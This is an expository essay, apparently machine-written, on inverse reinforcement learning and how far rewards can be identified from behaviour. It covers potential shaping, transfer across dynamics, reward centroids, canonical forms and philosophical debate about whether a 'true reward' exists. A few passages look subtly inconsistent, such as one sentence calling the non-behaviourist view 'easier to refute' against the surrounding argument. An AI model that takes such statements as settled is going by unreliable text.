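They state two conditions under which this works. The reference reward must itself depend only on the state, and the dynamics must be *decomposable*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. If both conditions hold and the learned state-only reward explains the expert's behaviour, then by their theorem it equals the reference reward up to a constant and gives the right policy under all dynamics.

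The reasoning is simplest when transitions are deterministic. For shaping to produce a reward that depends only on the current state, the potential must be the same at every state that could come next. Chains of links between such states reach every state, so the potential is the same everywhere, and a constant potential changes every reward by the same amount.

The worked example shows what can happen without the links. The theorem doesn't apply to it, because no state leads to both the goal and any other state. Each state has only one way in, so the shaped reward can be rewritten as a reward for arriving: 2.5 in L, −1.1 in D, 2 in the end state for stopping, and 5 at the goal and the exit. The shaped reward is therefore also state-only, and restricting rewards to state-only ones excludes nothing. But if a new move leads from S straight to the goal, the better route depends on which reward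 is used. The new move returns 10 under the original reward, more than the 9 for going through L, but only 5 under the shaped reward, less than the 7 for going through L.

When chance is involved, the links are not enough. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, every state is equally likely to come next. All states are linked, but the agent's choices have no consequences, so any state-only reward explains them. The condition should also require that actions have enough effect on which state comes next.

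Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward which gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is true of rewards defined on state and action, but their statement also covers rewards that can depend on the next state, and for those it is too strong. Potential shaping defined on state and next state keeps the right policy under all dynamics, as the swap illustrated.

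In their smallest experiment, they generated random tasks with 16 states and 4 actions, in which acting in one state earned a reward of 1. They trained an expert on this reward, which they hid from the learner. The state-only version of the algorithm recovered the reward up to a constant, while the version that could use actions recovered a shaped advantage function. Under new transition probabilities, the state-only reward led to optimal performance, but the other led to a policy only slightly better than random.

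Two larger experiments used simulated bodies. In the first, a point had to reach a target in a small maze by going around a wall on the left. After training, the researchers moved the opening to the right, and only the state-only version of their algorithm consistently got the point to the target. The rewards that used actions encouraged the old path, which was now blocked. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. An agent retrained on the state-only reward turned to face forward and crawled with its hind legs. It scored an average of 130.3 over five runs, compared with 315.5 for retraining on the reference reward. A policy copied from the expert without learning a reward scored −58.8, and an earlier reward-learning method scored −44.8 with actions and −43.4 without. The state-only reward therefore transferred where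 other methods failed, but achieved less than half the reference reward's score. As the earlier method's results show, a state-only restriction does not help when the method learns poorly in the first place.

Restricting a reward to states can lower performance. In a test in an unchanged setting, a simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could use actions and 891.9 with a state-only reward. A state-only reward cannot represent, for example, that some movements take more effort than others.

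These experiments are weaker evidence for a true reward than the word "recovered" suggests. In the small tasks, the learner found the hidden reward because the researchers had restricted its search to the right kind of function. A shaped reward would have fitted the behaviour equally well.

### Watching the expert in several environments

Extra data can replace some of this prior knowledge, if they come from an environment with different dynamics. Suppose an observer watches the noisily rational expert from the last section both before and after the swap. The observer knows β and assumes a reward stored by state and action. Write *left* and *right* for the rewards of the two moves, and *goal* and *exit* for the rewards of the two final steps. The observed margins give two equations:

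(left − right) + 0.9 × (goal − exit) = 3.6 before the swap,

(right − left) + 0.9 × (goal − exit) = 3.6 after it.

Adding them gives goal − exit = 4, and subtracting them gives left = right. This excludes the shaped reward, which makes the goal and the exit equal. But another shaped reward, with 5 at the goal, 1 at the exit, −0.5 for stopping and 0 for the moves, still explains the expert in both environments. A third environment could distinguish it from the original reward if stopping led to L and going left ended the episode. Stopping would then beat going left by 4 + 9 = 13 under the original reward and by −0.5 + 4.5 = 4 under the other.

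In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give general conditions under which this approach works. If a learner observes at least two experts whose environments have sufficiently different dynamics, the learned reward transfers to any dynamics. For a single expert, they guarantee transfer only to small changes in the dynamics. They also show that conditions that guarantee transfer when the experts' policies are fully known may not do so with finite data, because when two environments are nearly alike, a small error in estimating the policies can cause a large error in the reward.

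Expert demonstrations are hard to obtain, so it helps to choose the environments well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner pick the dynamics for each demonstration from a fixed list. For each candidate, their method estimates how sensitive the expert's behaviour would be to the features of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. A potential shaping that doesn't affect behaviour in one environment may affect it in another, and the method searches for environments where it does.

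They prove that after an initial phase of trying all the environments in turn, the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments are on the list. For an environment not on the list, the loss can include a second term that more demonstrations in the listed environments do not reduce. This term comes from features of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any of the listed ones.

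One experiment used generated tasks with 20 states and 5 actions, and gave the learner ten environments to choose from. After 100 demonstrations, the results were tested in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss in each column, multiplied by 100. The ten training environments differ from each other to a similar degree in the first column, while in the second some are nearly alike and others very different.

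| Method | Similar degree of difference | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the last two rows, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a copied policy. This is surprising, since researchers often justify learning a reward by saying that it transfers better than copied behaviour. An agent that optimises a badly identified reward in a new environment may pursue the reward's accidental features, while a copied policy at least repeats actions that made sense in the original environment.

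Another experiment used 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Actively choosing mazes did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking each maze in turn did with 100. The method often picked mazes in which walls cut off all the goals. In such a maze the expert wanders at random, which shows that no reachable state or move is better than another. This rules out any reward that favours steps along the old route to the goal.

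Villin and colleagues assume that the expert maximises the same reward in every environment and that the learner knows how noisy the expert's choices are. If the assumed noise is wrong, their guarantees hold with an additional error. Their method requires rewards to be defined on states and actions, so the redistribution in Theorem 4.2 doesn't arise.

### Choosing one reward without more data

Often nobody can collect demonstrations in a second environment. A learner then has to act on a *feasible set*, the set of all rewards that explain the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they use this set. Some pick an arbitrary reward from it. Others choose the policy that minimises the worst-case loss over the set. This can be too cautious, and it requires an artificial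 limit on the size of the rewards, because otherwise the worst-case loss is infinite. A third group minimises the average loss over the set.

Expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward. The learner can compute this average reward, called the *centroid*, and plan with it.

The result depends on how the average weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious weighting, which lets each reward vary between −1 and 1 and treats all combinations equally, favours some expert policies before any data arrive, because more combinations make those policies optimal. They propose a weighting that treats the relevant policies equally, and derive formulas for the centroid. For a Boltzmann-rational expert who visits every state, the centroid's reward for an action is the logarithm of the ratio of that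 action's probability to the probability of the expert's most likely action in that state.

In the worked example with β = 0.5, the formula gives 0 for left, −1.8 for right, −2.5 for stopping, and 0 at the goal and the exit. Doubling these values gives the shaped reward from the first section that uses the best return from each state as its potential. Averaging therefore gives the member of the class in which the goal is worth nothing. This makes no difference in the original task, and the authors prove that the centroid always leads to an optimal policy there. After the swap, an agent that uses the centroid goes left, to D.

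In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the movement actions, so that the action for left moved the agent right. With the centroid, the agent tried to repeat the expert's actions in the states where the expert had taken them, despite their new effects. This would suit an expert who cared about the actions but not one who cared about the destination, and the demonstrations don't show which kind the expert is. Lazzati and Metelli call their weighting a mathematical tool and do not assume that it describes where experts' rewards come from. The centroid therefore gives a learner a defensible policy when the evidence doesn't settle which reward the expert has, but it isn't itself evidence about that reward.

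### Testing in every environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the most demanding test to rewards that depend only on the state in which the agent arrives. They call two such rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies for every set of actions, every transition dynamics and every discount factor. They prove that this happens if and only if one reward is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states are equivalent to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The second version is in their canonical form, which sets the worst state to 0 and the best to 1. They regard the differences between equivalent rewards as only a matter of units of measurement.

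A gamble shows why no other change to the reward preserves optimal behaviour in every setting. Suppose two rewards agree on the best and worst states, but in canonical form a third state is worth 0.6 under one and 0.5 under the other. The agent can stay in the third state forever or take a gamble with a 55% chance of ending up in the best state forever and a 45% chance of ending up in the worst. The gamble is worth 0.55 under both rewards, so the agent stays under the first and gambles under the second.

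Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices here because these tasks never end, so the agent receives the constant at every step whatever it does. In the worked example, where stopping ends the episode, lowering all five rewards by 6 changed the agent's choice.

By this test, potential shaping makes a real difference. If we rewrite the worked example's shaped reward as rewards for arriving at each state, the goal and the exit have equal rewards. An agent might be able to either stay at the exit and collect the reward there repeatedly, or move to the goal and do the same. The shaped reward would make it indifferent between these options, whereas it would move to the goal under the original reward.

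The theorem covers only state rewards, but shaping fails a similar test for rewards of steps, and two discount factors are enough. Suppose that in tasks without end, adding a term F never changes the optimal policies, for any original reward and any dynamics, at either of the discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. By the theorem of 1999, F must be a potential shaping for both:

γ₁Φ₁(s′) − Φ₁(s) = γ₂Φ₂(s′) − Φ₂(s).

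Moving the terms for s′ to one side and those for s to the other gives γ₁Φ₁(s′) − γ₂Φ₂(s′) = Φ₁(s) − Φ₂(s). This holds for every pair of states, so both sides must equal the same constant. Since the discount factors differ, both potentials must then be constant, and so must F.

Amin and Singh show that an observer can find an agent's reward, up to scale and a constant, without watching the agent in every environment. If the observer can choose any dynamics for a fixed set of states and actions, a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically is enough. No number of experiments can rule out a constant reward, because it fits any behaviour. The observer must also assume that the agent's reward stays the same across environments.

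It is harder to say which rewards stay equivalent when the discount factor is fixed and only the dynamics vary. Three changes preserve the policy order under one fixed dynamics: potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution. Although only redistribution depends on the dynamics, Joar Skalse has shown that the other two are not the only changes that preserve the order under all dynamics at once, and has posed the correct condition as an open question.

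His counterexample uses two rewards that are zero everywhere except for one action in one state. For example, the first reward could be 10 if this action leads to state A and 1 if it leads to state B, with the values swapped in the second. Neither shaping nor scaling turns one into the other. But since all other rewards are zero, a policy's expected return is a positive number multiplied by how often it takes this action in that state, with later occasions discounted. The number depends on the dynamics and the reward but not on the policy, so both rewards always rank policies the same way. If the action can lead to neither A nor B, all policies tie under both rewards.

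In the earlier gamble between 10 and 0, changing the odds separated the two rewards because the agent could also choose a sure 4. Here it has no such alternative. The smaller payment must also be above zero, since otherwise dynamics that always led to the unpaid outcome would make all policies equal under one reward but not under the other. Identifying a reward with its ranking of policies under all dynamics therefore gives a well-defined class, but so far there is no general description of which rewards belong to it.

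## The case that a reward is only its class

If behaviour can at most single out a class of reward functions, it is tempting to conclude that there is nothing more to a reward than its class. This is the class-only view, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. All reward functions in a behavioural equivalence class give the same result on the test that defines the class.
2. This test covers everything that a reward is supposed to settle.
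3. Two descriptions that agree on everything they are supposed to settle differ only in notation.
4. So the members of a class differ only in notation, and none of them is the true reward.

The first premise is true by definition and the conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject the second or the third.

### The same incentives in different units

Amin and Singh give the simplest argument for the third premise. They compare two reward functions, with state rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), that differ only by a constant and a scale factor. The constant is background reward, and the scale factor is like a choice between dollars and cents. They conclude that the two functions are "simply different representations of the same incentives", so they count a learning method as successful if it outputs any member of the class.

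The units argument doesn't automatically extend to potential shaping. Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why an observer may fail to identify a reward. In *representational unidentifiability*, which they consider superficial, several functions express the same incentives. In *experimental unidentifiability*, the functions express different incentives, but the environments observed so far don't reveal the difference. The worked example's original and shaped rewards, when written as rewards for arriving in a state, lead to different behaviour in some environments, so the observer's difficulty in the example is experimental. Using the units argument to show that shaping is mere notation therefore takes it further than Amin and Singh do.

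Utility theory offers an older precedent. Choices between lotteries determine von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities only once a zero and a unit have been chosen, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do differently for temperature. It would be odd to ask whether an outcome's utility is really 10.

In the worked example, the return of a whole course of events corresponds to an outcome's utility. Shaping shifts every return by the same amount, 2, so the two sets of returns represent the same utilities with a different zero point. But shaping also changes how each return is divided among the steps, and we can't tell from choices between whole courses of events whether one division is more accurate than another.

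The new division works like a loan that the agent receives on entering L and repays one step later, with just enough interest to offset the discounting. An employee who gets an advance on these terms is no better or worse off, but the wage in the employment contract doesn't include the advance. A supporter of the class-only view has to say either that rewards have no such contract or that the contract is just one way of writing down the incentives.

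In one respect, shaping is even more harmless than a change of units, because a designer can add a new reward term afterwards without converting it. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 4.5 for going left. Under the original reward, left then returns 4.5 and right returns 5.4, so the agent goes right. Under the shaped reward, the returns are 2.5 and 3.4, and the agent also goes right. But if the designer had first doubled the original rewards, left would return 13.5 and right 10.8, so the agent would still go left. The designer would have to double the penalty too, just as one has to convert dollars to cents before adding them to cents.

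### The parallel with gauge freedom

In electromagnetism, many potentials describe the same electric and magnetic fields, and a *gauge transformation* turns one such potential into another. Physicists usually treat the differences between these potentials as only differences in description. If shaping is a transformation of this kind, the third premise covers shaping in addition to changes of units.

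Jenner and colleagues work out the parallel using calculus on graphs, where states are points and possible steps are arrows between them. The usual gradient of a function Φ assigns Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the arrow from s to s′. They add the discount factor γ to get γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the potential shaping term. The return, which is the sum of discounted rewards along a path, then corresponds to a line integral in ordinary calculus.

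They also define a *curl* for any pair of two-step routes with the same start and end. It is the return of one route minus the return of the other. Potential shaping has zero curl, so adding it to a reward never changes the reward's curl. If we count the goal and the exit as a single end state, the left and right routes in the example form such a pair, and their curl is the margin between them, which is 3.6 under both the original and the shaped reward. Similarly, in physics, the magnetic field is the curl of a potential, and a gauge transformation changes the potential but not the field. A supporter of the class-only view can say that the margin of 3.6 is as real as the field, and that the values 10 and 5 are as conventional as the potential.

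The treatment of shaping as a gradient is exact, but the analogy with physics is looser. Jenner and colleagues compare a reward function to a *Lagrangian*, a function in classical mechanics whose total over time, the *action*, determines the path a system takes. Adding the time derivative of any function to the Lagrangian changes the action by an amount that depends only on the start and end points, so the path stays the same. They call the analogy "certainly far from perfect" because time in mechanics is continuous and the motion is deterministic, whereas an agent usually acts in discrete steps and maximises an average over random outcomes.

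A more serious difficulty is that situations related by a symmetry of the equations can still be physically different. In *Sophistication about Symmetries*, Dewar (2019) gives an example from a simple theory of electromagnetism. One can add almost anything to the potential and then adjust the electric current so that the equations still hold. This is a symmetry of the theory, but Dewar regards it as a real physical change. He explains that the theory is incomplete, and that adding the equations for charged matter would remove the symmetry.

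A single decision task may be incomplete in the same way. Shaping is a symmetry of the worked example only while the discount factor stays at 0.9. So the parallel with physics supports the class-only view about shaping only if the task already includes everything relevant to the reward, which is the second premise.

### Three versions of the view

Some people who say that there is no true reward beyond the class may mean that there are no rewards at all, only a preference order. On this view, the agent ranks the policies open to it, and reward functions are a convenient way to record the ranking. "The goal is worth 10" is then like "the average family has 1.8 children", which is useful but doesn't describe any family.

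Others may mean that the reward exists and is the class itself, or whatever its members have in common. In the example, the reward would be the two margins, 3.6 and 5. On this view, no single step has a reward of its own, which is awkward for a designer who has to specify rewards step by step.

Another view is that every member of the class represents the same thing equally well. The goal is worth 10 in one notation and 5 in another, just as noon in London is one o'clock in Paris. Someone who holds this view can keep using reward functions as before, without singling one out as correct.

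Dewar draws a similar distinction for physical theories. In a world that contains only gloves, each labelled left-handed or right-handed, swapping the two labels makes no difference to how the gloves relate to each other. *Reduction* removes the unnecessary information by dropping the labels and recording only which gloves match. *Sophistication* removes it by keeping the labels but treating a description and its swapped version as having the same structure. Replacing a reward function with its margins is a reduction, while keeping reward functions and treating shaped versions as the same is closer to sophistication.

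Dewar also considers simply declaring that symmetry-related descriptions represent the same situation. He does not object to this, but he thinks it needs mathematical support because such descriptions can look very different, as the two versions of the worked example do. When the discount factor is fixed, the shaping terms cancel, which provides that support.

Philosophers of physics disagree about how much Dewar's distinction matters. Dewar finds that in typical cases the reduced and the sophisticated theory are equivalent in a precise mathematical sense. March and Read (2025) complain in *What is this sophistication thing anyway?* that nobody has stated the distinction clearly and in general terms. They propose to define it as a relation between two theories, a map connecting them, and a set of symmetries. Bradley and Weatherall (2026) argue in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated* that the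 distinction, as Dewar draws it, has no physical or philosophical importance. If they are right, the difference between calling the class the reward and calling its members equally good representations may be little more than verbal. Denying that there are any rewards would remain a separate, more radical position.

### Real preferences without real numbers

The class-only view can look like *behaviourism*, the view that talk about mental states only redescribes behaviour. Psychologists largely gave up behaviourism decades ago, but it is still influential in economics. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) criticise a version that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended in 2008, which holds that an economic theory's content is only what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent.

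Dietrich and List reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Choices can likewise be evidence for preferences and beliefs, which Dietrich and List consider as real as electrons. If they are right, the fact that two rewards lead to the same choices doesn't show that the rewards are the same.

The class-only view doesn't have to be behaviourist, however. Someone can accept that the agent in S really prefers the left route, and that this preference is an inner state that causes its choice, and still say that "10 and 6" and "5 and 5" are two ways of writing it down. Similarly, length is real although the metre is a convention. Even if preferences are real, it remains open which features of the numbers correspond to anything in the mind. The philosopher Lyle Zynda made a related point about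 degrees of belief in 2000. He argued that a person's preferences can support the claim that their beliefs follow the laws of probability if the numbers are only a way of representing beliefs, or if the underlying state is purely qualitative, such as being more confident of rain than of snow. Showing that the numbers themselves are real requires further arguments, for example from simplicity.

Amin and Singh's definition already goes beyond observed behaviour. If an agent always goes left, no observation can rule out that its reward is constant and it is indifferent between all actions. Yet the definition puts a constant reward in a different class from one that favours left, because it compares all the policies that are optimal under each reward, including those the agent never follows.

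But the non-behaviourist version is easier to refute. Dietrich and List also argue that scientists shouldn't decide in advance what counts as evidence, and that economists could learn from what people say and from their physiology as well as their choices. Anyone who agrees has to take seriously the possibility of evidence that an agent values the goal at 10 rather than 5. The second premise then becomes the claim that nothing in the agent's mind corresponds to the difference between members of the class, and that claim could be false.

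### What a representation theorem leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a *representation theorem*. Such theorems show that if someone's preferences satisfy certain conditions, one can represent the person as maximising expected utility. Many also derive the person's degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that being able to represent people this way doesn't tell us what beliefs and desires are. For example, one can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller even though it isn't human.

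Their main example is about Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences between actions stay the same. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and believes that a certain plan would do so, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem uses only his preferences, so it still gives him the beliefs and desires he had before the injury. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) makes the same point about belief, arguing that these theorems don't show that the probabilities they construct match a person's actual degrees of belief.

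The same gap exists for rewards. A program might contain nothing but a table that lists "left" for state S and the only available move for L and D. We can represent it as maximising the original reward, the shaped one, or any other member of the class, but it doesn't follow that the program has a reward, or has the class.

Zynda showed that different numbers can represent the same person's beliefs if the decision rule can also change. Suppose someone maximises expected utility, and we multiply each of their probabilities by 9 and add 1, so that they run from 1 to 10. The new numbers don't obey the laws of probability, but a decision rule that undoes the change before weighing the utilities leads to the same choices. Similarly, an agent that maximises the original reward behaves exactly like one that multiplies all the rewards by −1 and minimises the result, whatever the dynamics or discount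 factor.

A supporter of the class-only view can reply that rewards and costs are just two notations, as when engineers describe the same problem as minimising cost or maximising benefit, but this reply doesn't work for every exchange of this kind. One member of the class gives 0 for left, −3.6 for right, −5 for stopping, and nothing at the goal or the exit. An agent that looks only at the next reward goes left under this function, just as a far-sighted agent does under the original. If something blocks the step from L to the goal, so that L leads nowhere, the far-sighted agent goes right, for a return of 5.4, while the short-sighted agent still goes left. The two agents make decisions differently, and the choices in the original task don't show which way an agent uses.

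Meacham and Weisberg ask what connects the theorem's functions to people's actual beliefs and desires. If the connection is an empirical claim, the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer, which is hard to reconcile with maximising expected utility. If the connection is a matter of definition, then "utility" no longer means what people ordinarily mean by desire. Anyone who has utilities would also maximise them by definition, so it would be pointless to say that people ought to.

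The class-only view, likewise, is either a definition or a claim about agents. If it defines "reward" as whatever the members of a class share, then there is no true reward beyond the class, but only by definition. If it is a claim about agents, a theorem about behaviour can't establish it. The worry that nobody could fail to maximise is less serious here, because the policy order also ranks policies that the agent doesn't follow. So under every reward in the class, an agent that goes right does worse than it could.

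These objections don't support the privileged-reward view either. If an agent's choices don't show that it has the class, they certainly don't show that its goal is worth exactly 10. The class-only view is also more parsimonious. Physicists dropped absolute velocity from Newtonian mechanics because the laws are the same at any absolute velocity, and one might drop the true reward for the same reason. The strength of this argument depends on whether the differences between members of a class explain anything.

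### Would the finest test settle the matter?

Since different tests group rewards differently, critics can also object that "a reward is only its class" has no definite meaning until someone names a test. A natural reply is to use the finest possible test, which counts a difference as real if any behaviour in any setting would reveal it. This avoids an arbitrary choice and makes the second premise as plausible as possible. Amin and Singh's definition applies the same idea to optimal behaviour. But shaping then counts as a real difference, because changing the discount factor reveals it. For rewards that depend only on the state, the only differences left undetected are scale and an added constant. Most supporters of the privileged-reward view could accept those as a matter of units, so little would separate the two views.

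A supporter of the class-only view can still treat shaping as a difference in notation by counting the discount factor as part of the agent. An agent that cares less about the future has different preferences, so changing the discount factor replaces one agent with another instead of testing the same agent in a new setting. On this account, we represent a reward together with a discount factor, and the test should vary only the environment. The 1999 guarantee then ensures that no change in dynamics will distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, provided the shaping terms depend on where the agent arrives and not on which action it takes.

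This works well if the discount factor expresses impatience, but it may instead stand for a risk in the environment. Suppose that after the first step there is a 10% chance that the episode ends early, and the agent doesn't discount otherwise. Going left from S still returns 0.9 × 10 = 9. The shaping terms are now Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the agent gets 5 − 2 = 3 if it reaches L and 0 − 2 = −2 if the episode ends first. On average this is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−2) = 2.5, the same number as in the shaped reward.

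If the chance of reaching L falls to 30%, the average becomes 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (−2) = −0.5. Going left then returns −0.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 1 and stopping returns 2, so the agent stops, as it does under the original reward. If the designer had stored only the average of 2.5, going left would return 2.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 4 and the agent would go left. So when the discount factor represents a risk, shaping can still be just a change of notation, but only if the reward function lists interruptions as separate outcomes. If it contains only the five shaped numbers from the example, it differs from the original reward in substance. We can't determine which of these cases applies from choices in the original task, because an impatient agent and one that faces a risk would make the same choices there.

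The finest test also requires facts about what the agent would do in every possible environment. Such facts exist for a program that computes the best policy from a written reward function. For a person or an animal, they may not exist for very unfamiliar environments, or the reward itself may change with the environment. Meacham and Weisberg raise a similar objection to defining people's utilities by what they would prefer if their preferences were perfectly consistent, because people could become consistent in many ways and there is no evidence about which would happen. If an agent's behaviour in very unfamiliar environments is indeterminate, its reward isn't any single class, let alone a single function.

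### Why a canonical form is not a true reward

A whole class is inconvenient to work with, so researchers often replace it with a canonical form, a single member selected by a fixed rule. Many rules are reasonable and they give different members, so being the canonical form doesn't make a member the true reward.

Jenner and colleagues choose the equivalent reward with the smallest weighted sum of squared rewards over all possible steps. They compare this to gauge fixing, in which a physicist picks one potential out of many equivalent ones. The table applies their rule to the worked example with two sets of weights, keeping the potential at zero in the end states, and compares it with two other rules.

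| Rule | Left | Right | Stop | Goal | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the best return from each state as the potential | 0 | −3.6 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimise the sum of squares, with equal weights | 1.83 | −0.15 | −1.68 | 1.65 | −0.14 |
| Minimise the sum of squares, with the goal step weighted ten times as much | 2.61 | −0.43 | −2.18 | 0.23 | −0.39 |
| Give no reward for moving or stopping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.56 | 1.56 |

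All four functions have the original margins of 3.6 and 5, apart from rounding. But the goal, originally worth 10, is now worth 0, 1.65, 0.23 or 5.56, depending on the rule.

Jenner and colleagues point out that in continuous spaces, equal weights depend on how one describes the states, though they accept that such weights are arguably natural when there are finitely many states. Suppose that a state is the size of a cube, which can be recorded as the length of a side or as a volume. Equal weight for every centimetre of length is not equal weight for every cubic centimetre of volume, so two people who describe the same cubes differently would get different members of the class from the same rule.

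Even if everyone agreed on one rule, that rule couldn't find a true reward, because its only input is the class. Suppose one designer means the original reward in the worked example and another means the shaped one. The rule returns the same function for both, so it returns the wrong reward for at least one of them.

This does not prove that neither designer has a true reward. The zero of the Celsius scale is a convention, but thermodynamics later gave physicists a reason to single out absolute zero. That reason came from learning more about heat, and no rule for choosing among equivalent scales could have supplied it. Likewise, a reason to single out one reward would have to come from facts that the class leaves out, whether about the designer, the person or the agent.

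## The case that one member of the class is the real reward

People who believe in a true reward may point to what a reward is for, what the designer wanted, which function explains the behaviour most simply, or how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. Each can favour some members of a behavioural equivalence class over others, but they don't always favour the same ones.

### Final and instrumental rewards

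Someone who wants to reach the goal may be glad to arrive in L, but only because L leads to the goal. Reaching the goal has *final* value for them, meaning it matters for its own sake, while reaching L has only *instrumental* value. The original reward in the worked example fits this description, since it gives nothing for moving to L or D, 10 at the goal and 6 at the exit. The shaped reward gives 2.5 for moving to L and 5 at both the goal and the exit, as if reaching L mattered for its own sake and the goal and the exit were equally good.

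This favours the original reward only if we can define final value without choosing a reward first. Suppose we define a step's final value as its reward, and its instrumental value as the return that can follow it. Under the original reward, moving to L has a final value of 0 and an instrumental value of 10. Under the shaped reward, it has a final value of 2.5 and an instrumental value of 5. These definitions fit both functions equally well, so we can't use them to decide which one is right.

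Psychology seems to offer a more independent definition. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes an animal's *primary* rewards, which evolution hard-wired, from its *secondary* rewards, which the animal learned to associate with primary ones. In a learning program, secondary rewards come from the *value function*, the program's estimate of the return from each state. If we measure the secondary reward of a step as the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one, that reward is exactly a potential shaping term.

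However, being hard-wired is not the same as being final. Singh and colleagues count the enjoyment of exploration and play as a primary reward, because animals explore and play without first learning to link these activities to food or other biological needs. They think evolution probably made these activities rewarding because they helped animals reproduce. The same reward can therefore be final for the animal and instrumental for reproduction.

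Alternatively, we could test whether L has final value by making it a dead end, where the agent waits forever without reward. Under the original reward, going left then returns 0 and stopping returns 4. The shaped reward still gives 2.5 for entering L, but it also gives 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 for each step of waiting there. These penalties have a discounted total of −5 from L onwards, so going left returns 2.5 − 4.5 = −2, while stopping returns 2. Going left is worse than stopping by 4 under both rewards, so the 2.5 for entering L is not a sign of final value. The two rewards would rank the options differently only if someone kept the five shaped numbers and forgot to shape the reward for waiting.

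A better definition is based on people's reasons. An engineer who set Φ(L) to 5 because L seemed promising would lower it on learning that L leads nowhere, but would have no reason to change the reward of 10 at the goal. So the engineer values L instrumentally, and we can learn this without first deciding which reward is real. But this is a fact about the engineer, and the agent's choices don't reveal it.

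Even this fact doesn't single out one function. If the moves to L and D matter only for where they lead, their rewards should be zero. The members of the class that meet this condition give 10 − c at the goal, 6 − c at the exit and 4 − 0.9c for stopping, where c can be any number. With c = 4, for example, the rewards are 6, 2 and 0.4. In all these functions, the reward for arriving at the goal is 4 higher than for arriving at the exit, which rules out the shaped reward. But the goal's reward depends on c, so it need not be 10.

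### What the designer wants and what the agent is given

The engineer's reasons suggest a more direct argument for the original reward, that it expresses what the designer wants. But designers sometimes do better by giving an agent a different reward from the one they care about. Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the search for the best reward to give an agent the *optimal reward problem* in *Strong Mitigation* (2012).

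Singh and colleagues study this problem with evolution as the designer. They start with a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole history. The optimal reward for a particular agent is the one that leads to the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

In one of their experiments, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, 1.0 for being thirsty only, and 0.5 for being neither. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised a hungry agent for also being thirsty.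 Results were best when this penalty was 0.04 per step.

The best reward in this experiment and the fitness count belong to different classes, because shaping and scaling never change how a reward ranks policies, and these two functions rank some policies differently. An agent that never eats has a fitness of zero whether or not it drinks regularly, but the best reward ranks it higher if it does.

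Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute such results to the agent's limitations. They distinguish the designer's *objective reward* from the *internal reward* that the agent maximises. In one experiment, an agent looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can see a worm only when they are on the same square, and can't remember which corridors it has already searched.

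The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten. Sorg and colleagues compared it with internal rewards that also included a bonus for actions the agent had not recently taken on its current square. The best of these had a weight of 0.989 on the bonus and 0.147 on eating.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 6.0 |
| Maximises the objective reward | 0.0086 |
| Maximises the best internal reward | 74.5 |
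| Remembers where it has looked and plans accordingly | 115.3 |

The agent that maximised the designer's own objective ate less than one worm in 100,000 steps, far fewer than an agent that moved at random. The bonus made up for much of the agent's missing memory by sending it to places it had not visited for a while.

In another version, the agent could always see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. An internal reward helped most at intermediate planning depths. It made no difference to an agent that planned eight or more steps ahead, which was enough to reach food from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that agents without limitations gain nothing from a separate internal reward.

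The worked example shows the same difference within a single class, because a one-step planner stops under the original reward but goes left under the shaped one. A designer who wants such an agent to reach the goal should therefore give it the shaped reward but still judge the result by the original reward.

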